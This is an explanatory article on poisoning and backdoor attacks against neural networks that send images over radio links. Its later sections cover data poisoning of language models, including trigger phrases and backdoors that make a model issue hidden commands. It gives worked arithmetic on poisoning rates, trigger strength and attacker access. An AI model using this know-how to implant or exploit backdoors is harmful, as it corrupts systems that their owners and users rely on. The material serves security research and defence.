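# Poisoning attacks on neural networks that send and interpret images and signals over radio links

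## Learned radio links and the ways to corrupt their training

A conventional radio link sends an image in stages. The transmitter compresses the image (source coding), adds redundancy so that the receiver can repair errors (channel coding), and turns the resulting bits into radio symbols (modulation). The receiver reverses these steps. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built links that replace these stages with two neural networks. The encoder, at the transmitter, turns an image directly into radio symbols, and the decoder, at the receiver, turns the noisy symbols back into an image. The two networks learn together from example images. Engineers call this combined approach joint source-channel coding (JSCC).

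Many of these links are also designed for semantic communication, in which engineers judge a transmission by whether the meaning of the message survives, not only its bits or pixels. For example, a car may receive a photograph of the road that closely matches the original and still fail to recognize the traffic sign in it.

In a poisoning attack, also called a causative attack, someone corrupts the training data or the training process so that the trained network makes errors. On a link that carries images, the receiver can produce the wrong picture, or produce one that looks right but interpret it wrongly. How serious the threat is depends mostly on how much corruption an attack needs and what access the attacker must already have, and researchers do not always measure these the same way.

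### One handwritten digit, from pixels to meaning

*Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2022) describes a link small enough to trace number by number. Its messages are handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.

Take an image of a four. It has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a grey value that the system rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The encoder squeezes these 784 numbers through a layer of 196 units and puts out 75. Those 75 numbers are the radio signal, and the channel adds random noise to each of them. The decoder takes the 75 noisy numbers, expands them through another layer of 196 units, and produces 784 values again, which are the rebuilt image. A third network, the task classifier, then reads the rebuilt image through layers of 64 and 32 units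 and gives ten probabilities, one for each digit. If "4" gets the highest probability, the meaning has survived. In symbols:

x → z = E(x) → ẑ = z + n → x̂ = D(ẑ) → C(x̂)

Here x is the image, E the encoder, n the noise, D the decoder and C the classifier. The noise in this model is additive white Gaussian noise, which means independent random values from a bell curve. Many papers add fading, the rise and fall of signal strength as radio waves bounce off buildings and vehicles, so the receiver gets ẑ = Hz + n, where H is a random gain. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) use this form in *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*. They also explain, importantly for attackers, that the channel is usually a simulated layer inside the network during training. This layer has no adjustable parts, but corrections can flow back through it from decoder to encoder.

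The number of symbols sent per image is called the number of channel uses. The digit link uses 75 by default, or roughly one transmitted number for every ten pixels. *Will 6G be Semantic Communications?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of much stronger compression that reduces the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph to 20, or 0.65%. Symbol counts from different papers are not always comparable, because many later systems send complex symbols, which carry two real numbers each. Wan and colleagues report the ratio of complex symbols to image values, so a ratio of 1/12 on a 3,072-value photograph means 256 symbols, or 512 real numbers.

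The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures channel quality. *MROP* (2026), a paper on a defence for JSCC links, uses the standard notation, in which P is the average transmit power, σ² is the noise power, and the SNR in decibels is 10 log₁₀(P/σ²). At 0 dB, the signal and noise have equal power. The signal has about three times the power of the noise at 5 dB, the default in the digit link, and a hundred times at 20 dB. At −15 dB, the noise has about thirty times the power of the signal.

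The basic measure of how accurately the picture is rebuilt is mean squared error (MSE), the squared difference between each rebuilt pixel and its original, averaged over all pixels. *Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the same link, reports an MSE of 0.026 at 0 dB, 0.019 at 5 dB and 0.016 at 10 dB, with 40 channel uses. An MSE of 0.019 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 35 grey levels out of 255, which is visible but leaves most digits legible.

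Papers on photographs usually convert the MSE into peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), 10 log₁₀(L²/MSE), where L is the largest possible pixel value. With L = 1, an MSE of 0.019 gives about 17 dB, and 40 dB would require an MSE of 0.0001. A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original. PSNR describes the picture, unlike SNR, which describes the channel. A few papers also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and correlation of two images and reaches 1 when they are identical.

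### The training loss, and why training goes in rounds

To train a network is to adjust its internal numbers, step by step, so as to lower a penalty called the loss. For the encoder and decoder of the digit link the loss is

L = R + w · max(S − τ, 0)

R is the MSE between the original and the rebuilt image. S is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled digit. S is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The threshold τ is the classifier's loss on clean images that were not sent over a channel. The weight w, which Sagduyu and colleagues set at 0.2, determines how much preserving meaning counts relative to reconstructing pixels.

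The "max" keeps the second term from falling below zero. Suppose R is 0.019, S is 0.30 and τ is 0.10 (the last two figures are invented for the example). The loss is then 0.019 + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.059, and most of it comes from misread digits. Once S drops to 0.10, the second term is zero and training reduces only the pixel error, so it doesn't push the link to make digits easier to read than the clean originals were.

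This loss requires a classifier. A classifier trained only on clean digits does badly on rebuilt ones, especially at low SNR, because its training data lacks the distortions that the channel and decoder introduce. It should be trained on rebuilt images, but producing them requires a trained encoder and decoder, whose loss already includes the classifier. Sagduyu and colleagues solve this by alternating between the two. They first train the classifier on clean digits. In each round, they then retrain the encoder and decoder against the previous round's classifier, collect the rebuilt images, and retrain the classifier on those. New training samples therefore enter the process in every round.

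The same arrangement carries corruption to all three networks. An attacker might add a small white mark to the corner of an image of a four and change its label to nine. When the encoder and decoder train, R rewards them for reproducing the mark, because the marked image is now the original they have to match. The false label also raises S and pushes them towards rebuilt images that the classifier would read as a nine. The classifier then trains on the rebuilt image with the label nine and learns to connect the mark with that label. In the next round, this altered classifier helps to train the encoder and decoder again.

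A wrong label can also contribute more to the semantic loss than its share of the data suggests. If a classifier is right and fairly confident on 99 images, with a loss of 0.05 each, and gives a probability of 0.01 to the wrong label on one more, the average loss rises from 0.05 to about 0.096, and the wrong label accounts for almost half of it.

Some links are laid out differently. In the 2024 design by Sagduyu and colleagues, the classifier works directly on the received signal, alongside the image decoder, and all the networks train jointly on a weighted sum of losses. A false label still affects the encoder, but it affects the image decoder only through what the encoder sends. The JSCC systems that Wan and colleagues attack train on image error alone, and the classifier only scores the results afterwards, so an attacker has to corrupt the images rather than the digit labels. *Secure Semantic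 Communications via AI Defenses* (2026), a survey, points out that developers often reuse such models for other tasks and deployments, and any corruption carries over with them.

### Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and exploration

Much of the vocabulary for these attacks is common to all of machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks first by when they happen, and poisoning happens during training. The two types are data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and model poisoning, where the attacker changes the network's parameters directly. Model poisoning is most common where many participants train one network together, or where a supplier delivers a finished one.

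An evasion attack alters the inputs of a trained network without interfering with its training. On the digit link, the attacker can alter the image before it reaches the encoder or transmit a weak signal that adds to the decoder's input. Many wireless papers call these "adversarial attacks", which is confusing because poisoning attacks are adversarial too. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (2020) notes that most of the wireless work up to then concerned evasion of a single kind of network, the classifier that recognises a signal's modulation.

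In a backdoor attack, or Trojan attack, the attacker poisons the training so that the network misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present, and later presents the trigger. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, describe it as a combination of causative and evasion attacks. Triggers in the radio literature include marks on an image, shifts in the phase of a signal, added waveforms, and particular states of the channel. Channel-state triggers are a partial exception to NIST's rule that a backdoor attacker needs control of data both in training and in use, because ordinary changes in the channel can activate the backdoor with no attacker present.

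In an exploratory attack, or inference attack, the attacker tries to learn how the network behaves without changing anything, for instance by watching when a transmitter sends and training a model to copy its decision rule. This is typically a first step towards one of the other attacks.

Researchers measure a backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the system gives the output the attacker chose. If an attacker who wants fours read as nines sends 100 fours with the trigger, and the receiver reads 90 of them as nines, the rate is 90%. Guessing at random among ten digits would give about 10%, so a rate near that means the attack failed. When the attacker wants any wrong answer, Sagduyu and colleagues use the same term for the error rate, which is much easier to raise.

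An attack's success rate must be read alongside the system's performance on inputs without the trigger, because a link that fails on everything will soon alert its owner. Sagduyu and colleagues therefore track the poisoned system's accuracy on clean images of all digits, its accuracy on clean images of the digit under attack, and the accuracy of an unpoisoned system for comparison. For attacks that make the receiver output a chosen wrong picture, Wan and colleagues compute PSNR twice. A high PSNR between the output and the attacker's picture means that the attack worked, and a high PSNR between clean images and their reconstructions means that it stayed hidden.

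### Features, labels and the attacker's access

A training example for a classifier consists of features, which are the network's input, such as pixels or received symbols, and a label, which is the answer the network should learn to give. Early wireless papers differ on which of these poisoning corrupts. In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) first define poisoning as falsifying labels, but later apply the term to jamming a transmitter while it gathers data on whether a channel is free, which corrupts the features.

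Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks*, use the now common distinction between dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters both the data and the label, and clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters only the data. Dirty-label poisoning is easier to catch because anyone who looks at the example can see that the label is wrong, as when an image of a four is labelled "nine". Clean-label poisoning leaves no such mismatch, and according to the survey of AI defences, it can gradually shift the boundaries between meanings without changing overall accuracy.

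This distinction is less clear for image links. The decoder, which rebuilds the image, is trained to match the original, so an attacker who replaces that target with another image has in effect changed a label, even if the dataset has no labels in the ordinary sense. An attacker who adds a mark to a stored image changes both the encoder's input and the decoder's target.

Which of these changes an attacker can make depends on access. The attacker with the least access can only transmit radio signals. Unlike an attacker who works on image files, this one usually cannot touch the network's input directly, may measure different features from those the victim uses, and may not share the victim's labels (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021, *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security*). Such an attacker can distort received features but cannot rewrite a stored label. Radio signals also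 cannot affect training that runs entirely on simulated noise, as it does for the digit link. Over-the-air poisoning therefore needs a system that learns from signals it has received, such as a receiver that keeps adjusting itself to pilots, the known symbols that a transmitter sends for calibration.

An attacker with data access can change some of the stored training examples, including their labels. The example of the marked four labeled as a nine depends on this access. Such access is plausible when a developer downloads training data or collects it from many contributors.

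Training control gives the attacker the most power. The attacker runs the training, chooses the loss function and the data, and hands over a finished network. Wan and colleagues assume that the victim has outsourced training to the attacker. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning*, where the attacker adds terms to the loss that reward wrong outputs. NIST's list of six attacker capabilities is more detailed, with separate entries for model parameters, source code, test inputs and queries, but for radio links these three levels determine most of what an attack can do.

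An attack's name is a poor guide to the access it requires. *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) presents an "over-the-air" backdoor on a receiver that serves two transmitters. The trigger is a radio waveform that the attacker adds to the received signal. But on poisoned training steps, the attack also replaces the correct label with the attacker's own for only one of the two transmitters. An attacker cannot do this by radio, so the attack requires radio access when the link is in use and something much closer to control of training beforehand.

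### How researchers count corruption

The usual measure is the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker corrupts, but it can be unclear which data the share is taken from. Sagduyu and colleagues use a "Trojan ratio", the ratio of training samples that carry the trigger, with a default of 0.25. In their standard experiment, every poisoned image is a four. Fours make up only about a tenth of MNIST, so fours with the trigger cannot be a quarter of the whole set unless the attacker adds copies. The ratio probably means a quarter of the fours, which would be about 1,500 images, or 2.5% of the training set. The attacker would then need to corrupt far fewer images than a quarter of the whole set.

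Yang and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the share of the whole training set selected for poisoning, but they make several poisoned copies of each selected image, with triggers of different strength. At a rate of 5% and four strengths, the poisoned copies would equal 20% of the original set. Since training uses the original images and the poisoned copies together, about one image in six would be poisoned.

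Two other papers define the poisoning rate per training step. Networks learn from small batches of images, and Wan and colleagues poison a fixed share of every batch. Their lowest setting is 1% of a batch of 128, or about one image. In the attack on two transmitters, Sagduyu and colleagues choose at random, at each step, whether to poison the whole batch. At a rate of 0.1, each batch has a one-in-ten chance of being poisoned. Over the 100 passes through the data that they run, the chance that a given image is never poisoned is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, so all but one or two of 50,000 training photographs would be poisoned at some point. The rate measures how often the attacker interferes with training, and someone who could corrupt only a tenth of a stored dataset would not have the same power.

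A percentage also doesn't show the number of examples. One per cent is 600 images in MNIST but would be 10,000 in a collection of a million, and the number matters more than the percentage to an attacker who has to plant examples one by one.

The remaining measures describe the trigger. On an image, its size can be measured by the number of changed pixels. The mark in the digit experiments covers 9 of 784 pixels, or 1.1%. On a black background, it changes the image by an MSE of about 0.011, less than the 0.019 that the link introduces at 5 dB with 40 channel uses. For triggers that spread over the entire image, Yang and colleagues instead scale the strength of the pattern.

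The natural measure of a trigger in the radio signal is its transmit power, but papers compare that power with different references. The 2026 attack paper uses the trigger-to-signal ratio, in which −10 dB means the trigger has a tenth of the signal's power. Other papers compare an attacker's signal with the receiver's noise. At an SNR of 20 dB, where the 2026 experiments ran, a trigger 10 dB below the signal is 10 dB above the noise, so the same transmission could be reported as −10 dB or +10 dB.

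## How corrupted examples change what a network learns, and how many it takes

The word "causative" comes from computer security. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) discusses intrusion detection systems, which learn from past network traffic to tell ordinary activity from break-ins. It distinguishes causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not affect training. Its exploratory category was wider than today's because it included searching for break-ins that the trained system would miss, which most authors now call evasion.

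Barreno and colleagues also sorted attacks by aim. An integrity attack gets particular bad inputs accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. On an image link, a backdoor is close to a causative integrity attack, and corruption that degrades every picture is a causative availability attack. The two can need very different amounts of corruption, largely because of simple arithmetic. Barreno and colleagues also warned that causative attacks are easier against a system that keeps learning while in use, and that gradual ones may be hard to detect. This applies to receivers that keep adjusting to pilots.

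*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, used "poisoning" for attacks that inject specially crafted points into the training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail. They made it useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. The same share does much less general damage to a network that learns to rebuild pictures.

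### Corrupted targets and the average picture

Suppose an attacker leaves the transmitted image x alone but, in a random share ε of the training examples, replaces the picture that the decoder has to match with a fixed image t. When the decoder receives the signal for x, its target is x with probability 1 − ε and t with probability ε. If it outputs z, the expected squared error at each pixel is

(1 − ε)(z − x)² + ε(z − t)²

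This is smallest where its slope is zero, which means (1 − ε)(z − x) + ε(z − t) = 0, and so

z = (1 − ε)x + εt

The ideal output is therefore the right picture with a faint copy of t over it. This shifts each pixel by ε(t − x) and adds a mean squared error (MSE) of ε²D, where D is the mean squared difference between the two pictures. If D = 0.1, the pixels typically differ by about a third of the full range. With ε = 0.01, the added MSE is then 0.00001, and this alone would limit the PSNR to 50 dB. The limit is 30 dB at ε = 0.1 and 16 dB at ε = 0.5. Because the added MSE is proportional to the square of the share of corrupted targets, corrupting a tenth as many targets adds a hundredth of the MSE.

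Channel noise already causes a much larger error than that on the digit link, an MSE of 0.019 at its default SNR. The decoder cannot recover x exactly from a noisy signal, so x in the formula becomes the clean estimate, the best reconstruction that an unpoisoned decoder could make from the same signal. For an ideal decoder, the errors from noise and poisoning add up. To double the link's error, the attacker would have to replace about 44% of the targets.

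The attacker must also be able to change the target without changing the input. If the attacker only adds copies of t to the stored images, t becomes both the input and the target in those examples, and the link learns to send t well. This does little harm to other pictures, because their signals differ from the signal for t.

In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) use this averaging to train a network on noisy targets. The single number with the smallest squared error against a set of unreliable thermometer readings is their mean. A network trained on squared error in effect finds such a mean for every input, so adding noise with a mean of zero to its targets leaves the ideal output unchanged. They trained a 30-layer network to clean up noisy photographs, first with clean photographs as targets and then with other noisy copies. Averaged over three test collections, the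 results were 31.63 dB with clean targets and 31.61 dB with noisy ones, and training took no longer with the noisy targets. When they blurred the noise so that errors in neighbouring pixels were correlated, training slowed down, but the final quality stayed within 0.1 dB.

Those tests had an unlimited supply of noisy examples. When the number is limited, some noise remains after averaging, with variance inversely proportional to the number of examples. *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) describes the practical effect as a slight drop in performance.

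Corruption that pulls in one direction does not average out. Lehtinen and colleagues also covered their training images with random lettering in random colours. Training on squared error then shifts the output towards the average colour of the text, a medium grey. They avoided this by training on absolute error, which is minimised by the median of the targets and so can tolerate outliers in up to half of the data. By the same logic, a decoder trained on absolute error would ignore the fixed image t completely until it made up half of the targets, and would output t once it made up more. With squared error, the output would move towards t gradually as its share of the targets grew.

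The square law holds well beyond image decoders. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that if the loss varies smoothly with the poisoned share around a well-defined clean optimum, the network's parameters shift in proportion to the share and its error on clean data generally grows as the share squared. They turned to the theory to explain their earlier experiments, which depart from the square law. When they trained language models on text with a controlled fraction of corruption, the damage followed a non-integer power of the share, and that power changed with model size and training time. Their proposed explanation involves data in which rare examples carry much of the information. It gives powers below 2, which means a small amount of poison does more harm than the square law predicts. The figures of 50, 30 and 16 dB are therefore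 idealised, and a real link could do worse.

### Wrong labels

Corruption affects a classifier differently because a classifier picks a single label. Trained on the cross-entropy loss with plenty of data, it ideally gives each label a probability equal to that label's frequency among similar inputs. If 5% of fours are labeled "nine", it gives "nine" a probability of 0.05 and still predicts "four". Wrong labels make it less confident, but they change its prediction only when one of them becomes the most common label.

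Suppose someone changes a share p of all labels in a dataset of ten digits, each to one of the nine wrong digits at random. The right label keeps a share of 1 − p and each wrong one gets p/9, so the right label remains the most common until p reaches 90%. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, with K classes, certain kinds of deep network reach the best possible accuracy as the data grow without limit, provided the share of random errors is below (K − 1)/K.

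An attacker who only wants one class mistaken for another needs far fewer wrong labels. Labeling just over half of the fours as nines is enough to make the network classify fours as nines. In a balanced set of ten digits, this is about 5% of all labels, or about 3,000 images in MNIST. The attack is also easy to notice, because the network would misclassify nearly all clean fours and its overall accuracy would fall by about ten percentage points.

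Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how close real networks come to the limit for random errors. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled examples for each one. On MNIST they went up to α = 100. Since a random label is right one time in ten, 10.9% of the labels were correct at that level, while each wrong digit accounted for 9.9%. A four-layer convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters, still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. The accuracy of a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to about 40%.

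On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy when trained with ten random labels for every correct one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels for every correct one had the true class among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues attribute the result to how training averages its corrections over a batch of images. Corrections from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from the slightly more frequent correct labels add up. Larger batches made their networks more robust, as expected from this explanation.

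They then skewed the errors on MNIST, keeping 20 noisy labels for each correct one while making one wrong label more and more common. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that label was nearly as frequent as the right one. Accuracy thus depends on how much more frequent the right label is than the most common wrong one, and an attacker who can choose the labels will try to shrink that gap directly.

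These results do not establish a safety margin for a poisoned link. The experiments never reduced the number of correct examples, whereas an attacker who changes stored labels removes a correct example with each change. The networks also needed more correct examples as the noise grew. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, which means 22,000 and 510,000 examples in total. Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates (the size of the training steps) for each noise level and kept the best, but a developer unaware of the corruption might not retune. They also state that they studied noise without an adversary.

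### Why a trigger escapes the averaging

One of their side experiments helps explain backdoors. They added randomly labelled examples to CIFAR-10 from three sources. Mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs lowered accuracy the most. Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, lowered it about half as much. No quantity of white-noise images lowered it. White noise is easy to distinguish from photographs, so a network can fit the false labels on the noise without changing how it classifies photographs.

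A trigger separates poisoned examples from clean ones in the same way. Suppose that a share ε of the training examples carry the trigger and have t as their target, while the rest are clean. The decoder sees only the received signal y. Let π be the probability that a training signal like y carried the trigger. The output with the smallest squared error is then

z = (1 − π) · (the clean estimate) + πt

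This has the same form as before, but π now depends on the signal. Bayes' rule gives its value:

π/(1 − π) = ε/(1 − ε) × Λ

Here Λ is how many times more likely the signal y is with the trigger than without it. When 1% of the training set is poisoned, the odds of a trigger start at 1 to 99, so Λ must reach 99 before π reaches one half. At 25%, Λ only has to reach 3.

For a task classifier, π = 0.5 is enough, because the attacker's label then becomes the most likely answer. A decoder that has to output the attacker's picture needs a higher π, since π = 0.5 gives an even blend of two pictures. With D = 0.1, matching the attacker's picture at 30 dB requires π = 0.9. The signal must then be 891 times as likely with the trigger as without it at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 27 times as likely at 25%.

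The formula also explains how the backdoor stays hidden. If a clean signal is a hundred times more likely without the trigger than with it, then at a poisoning rate of 1%, π is about 0.0001. The faint trace of t then adds about 10⁻⁹ to the MSE, which is too little to see or measure on a noisy link.

The share of poisoned examples should be measured among examples that produce similar signals. If an attacker puts the trigger on a quarter of the fours, or 2.5% of the whole set, a marked four competes mostly with clean fours. These outnumber the marked ones 3 to 1, while clean images in the whole set outnumber them 39 to 1. The same number of poisoned images therefore has more effect when they all come from one class.

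The evidence a trigger provides depends on the noise. In the simplest case, the receiver knows what the clean signal would be, and the trigger shifts it by a fixed pattern. If s is the total size of that shift in standard deviations of the noise, the typical natural logarithm of Λ is s²/2. A ratio of 99, for a poisoning rate of 1%, needs s of about 3.0, and a ratio of 3, for a rate of 25%, needs about 1.5. The lower rate therefore only doubles the required shift. Spread evenly over the 75 channel uses of the digit link, a shift of 3.0 has about an eighth of the noise power per symbol.

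This is the easiest case for the attacker. Real clean digits vary, so a trigger has to stand out from that variation as well as from the noise. When the trigger is a mark on the image, it first has to pass through the encoder, which may discard it. Training helps the attacker here, because the decoder can match its poisoned targets only if the encoder passes on some sign of the mark. More channel noise makes the mark harder to detect at the receiver. Sagduyu and colleagues later measured how SNR affects a backdoor on the digit link.

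### What limited networks and finite data change

All of this assumes that the network can compute π exactly and has unlimited training data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a limited network. Their model has two classes of points with Gaussian noise. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction of one class and relabels those points as the other class. They ask how strong the trigger must be for the attack to reach a chosen success rate.

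If a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, the trigger strength an attacker needs grows as one over the square root of the poisoned fraction. Cutting that fraction a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the network also has one adjustable feature that responds to the square of its input, and training has aligned that feature with the trigger, the required strength grows as one over the fourth root. The same hundredfold cut then requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. For an ideal network, cutting the poisoned fraction from 1% to 0.01% would require a trigger only about 1.4 times as strong.

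The gap is also large in absolute terms. Suppose the clean classes each lie two noise standard deviations from the midpoint between them, and 1% of one class is poisoned. According to Seddik and Seddik's formula, the additive network needs a trigger of about 23 standard deviations for the attack to succeed 90% of the time. A network that weighed the evidence perfectly would need about 4.6, by the same arithmetic as for the ideal decoder.

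This means that a network's ability to learn new features, which makes it useful, also makes it easier to attack. In the paper's experiments on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, attacks on networks that learned their own features also needed a weaker trigger than attacks on networks with frozen features, at every poisoned fraction. In the paper's theory, the attack also barely affects accuracy on clean data, which changes only with the square of the poisoned fraction.

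These formulas depend on the share of poisoned examples but not on their number, which also matters when data is finite. One per cent of 100 images is a single image, and a network may learn to recognise that image without learning anything about the trigger, whereas 1% of a large collection gives it thousands of images that differ in everything except the trigger. However, large networks can memorise individual examples, so a few poisoned ones may have more influence than averaging over the data would give them. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

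### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made backdoors in neural networks a subject of their own. It assumed a powerful attacker, someone paid to train a customer's network who could change the training data, the settings or the parameters themselves. The customer would check the network on private test data before accepting it. In practice, Gu and colleagues mostly poisoned the data. They copied randomly chosen training images, added a trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels and trained the network on the original and altered images together.

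On MNIST's handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner. The single-pixel attacks covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. They raised the error on clean digits by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer's test would have found nothing wrong. On digits with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. A harder version, in which the trigger made the network read every digit as one higher, succeeded 99.44% of the time on average.

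The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner is always dark in clean images, so a bright pixel there could only be the trigger. This made the trigger easy to learn from a small share of the examples. Triggers are rarely this unambiguous on a radio link, because noise can make a clean signal resemble a triggered one.

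They also trained a detector for US traffic signs, using a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower as triggers, each about the size of a sticky note. The detector read between 90.3% and 94.2% of the marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs changed little with the square and the flower but fell from 90.0% to 87.1% with the bomb, a drop that a careful customer might notice. When they put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

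The backdoor partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned network for US traffic signs on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 61.6% of Swedish signs with the trigger, compared with 70.2% for a network built from an unpoisoned original. Amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger widened the gap but also lowered accuracy on clean signs.

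*BadNets* showed that a network can contain a backdoor and still pass ordinary tests. It gave little indication of how little poisoned data a backdoor requires, and an attacker who runs the training has no strong reason to minimise the amount. The question became pressing when developers began to train on data from the public web, where an outsider can plant examples but cannot control the training.

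### Three hundred images among three million

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models that learn from online pictures and captions by giving each picture and its caption similar internal codes. The attacker adds pictures that carry a small checkered patch, with captions that describe a chosen object. In a collection of three million, 300 such pictures (0.01%) made the trained model classify pictures with the patch as the chosen object half of the time. Earlier attacks that left labels correct had needed about 1% of the training data on average.

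Making the model misread one particular picture took even fewer poisoned examples. Three out of three million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 out of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time.

Carlini and Terzis then kept the number of poisoned images fixed and varied the size of the clean dataset. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor stayed almost equally strong from 50,000 training examples to three million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, its strength stayed steady up to about a million examples but fell at two and three million. This suggests that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and that this minimum rises once clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by enough.

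These comparisons measure how much more alike the model's codes for two pictures became when both had the patch. Measuring the attack success rate instead would have required training too many models. The paper shows that similar codes make the same classification more likely, but a constant score on this measure does not guarantee a constant success rate.

Larger models were also more likely to acquire the backdoor. A model with one million parameters never did, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. In images of 224 × 224 pixels, patches of 4 × 4 pixels worked, but patches of 2 × 2 failed.

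### Whether the number or the share matters

The largest test of the question used language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, mostly about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In each of these documents, a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger phrase appears, then produces gibberish.

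The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the po
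isoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

However, the experiment increased model size and training text together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the extra text may have weakened the poison while the extra size made the model more sensitive to it, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues partly separated them by training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual text, and the result held over that fourfold range. They ran a better check during fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a finished language model into an assistant. They used a single model with eight billion parameters and raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

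The "near-constant" threshold is approximate. The experiments used 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the true threshold could more than double from one model to another without being detected.

The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute also tested how the arrangement of poisoned examples affects a model learning to switch from English to German at a trigger. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the switch. They suspect that the number of training steps containing poison matters, since each batch gives only one step however many poisoned examples it holds. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In its summary of the study, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

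*SilentCall* (2026) supports the importance of the number of poisoned examples and shows how much the number needed can vary. It describes backdoors that make a language model issue hidden commands to other software. In 161 training runs on a model with four billion parameters, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. A high share could not make up for too few examples, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, and success did not rise or fall steadily with the share. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so these runs are weak evidence about very large clean sets.

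*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) covers a wider range and finds that the share of poisoned examples matters near the threshold. Its poisoned models answer in German when addressing Michael. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened this behaviour once a training batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the highest rate of German answers stayed between 42% and 62% at every size tested, up to 400,000 clean examples. Carlini and Terzis found much the same pattern with 75 and 300 pictures. The threshold also differed between models. One needed between 400 and 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones to learn the behaviour, while a smaller model showed no sign of it with 750 in a training set of 30,000 and answered in German at a rate of only 4.7% with 1,500.

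The most direct evidence that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which tries to implant a more complicated behaviour and then continues with several stages of ordinary training. After those stages, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts at poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005% of the training text. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, one of the sizes in the paper, the lower rate amounts to 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Each result comes from a single run, and the later training may account for part of the failure.

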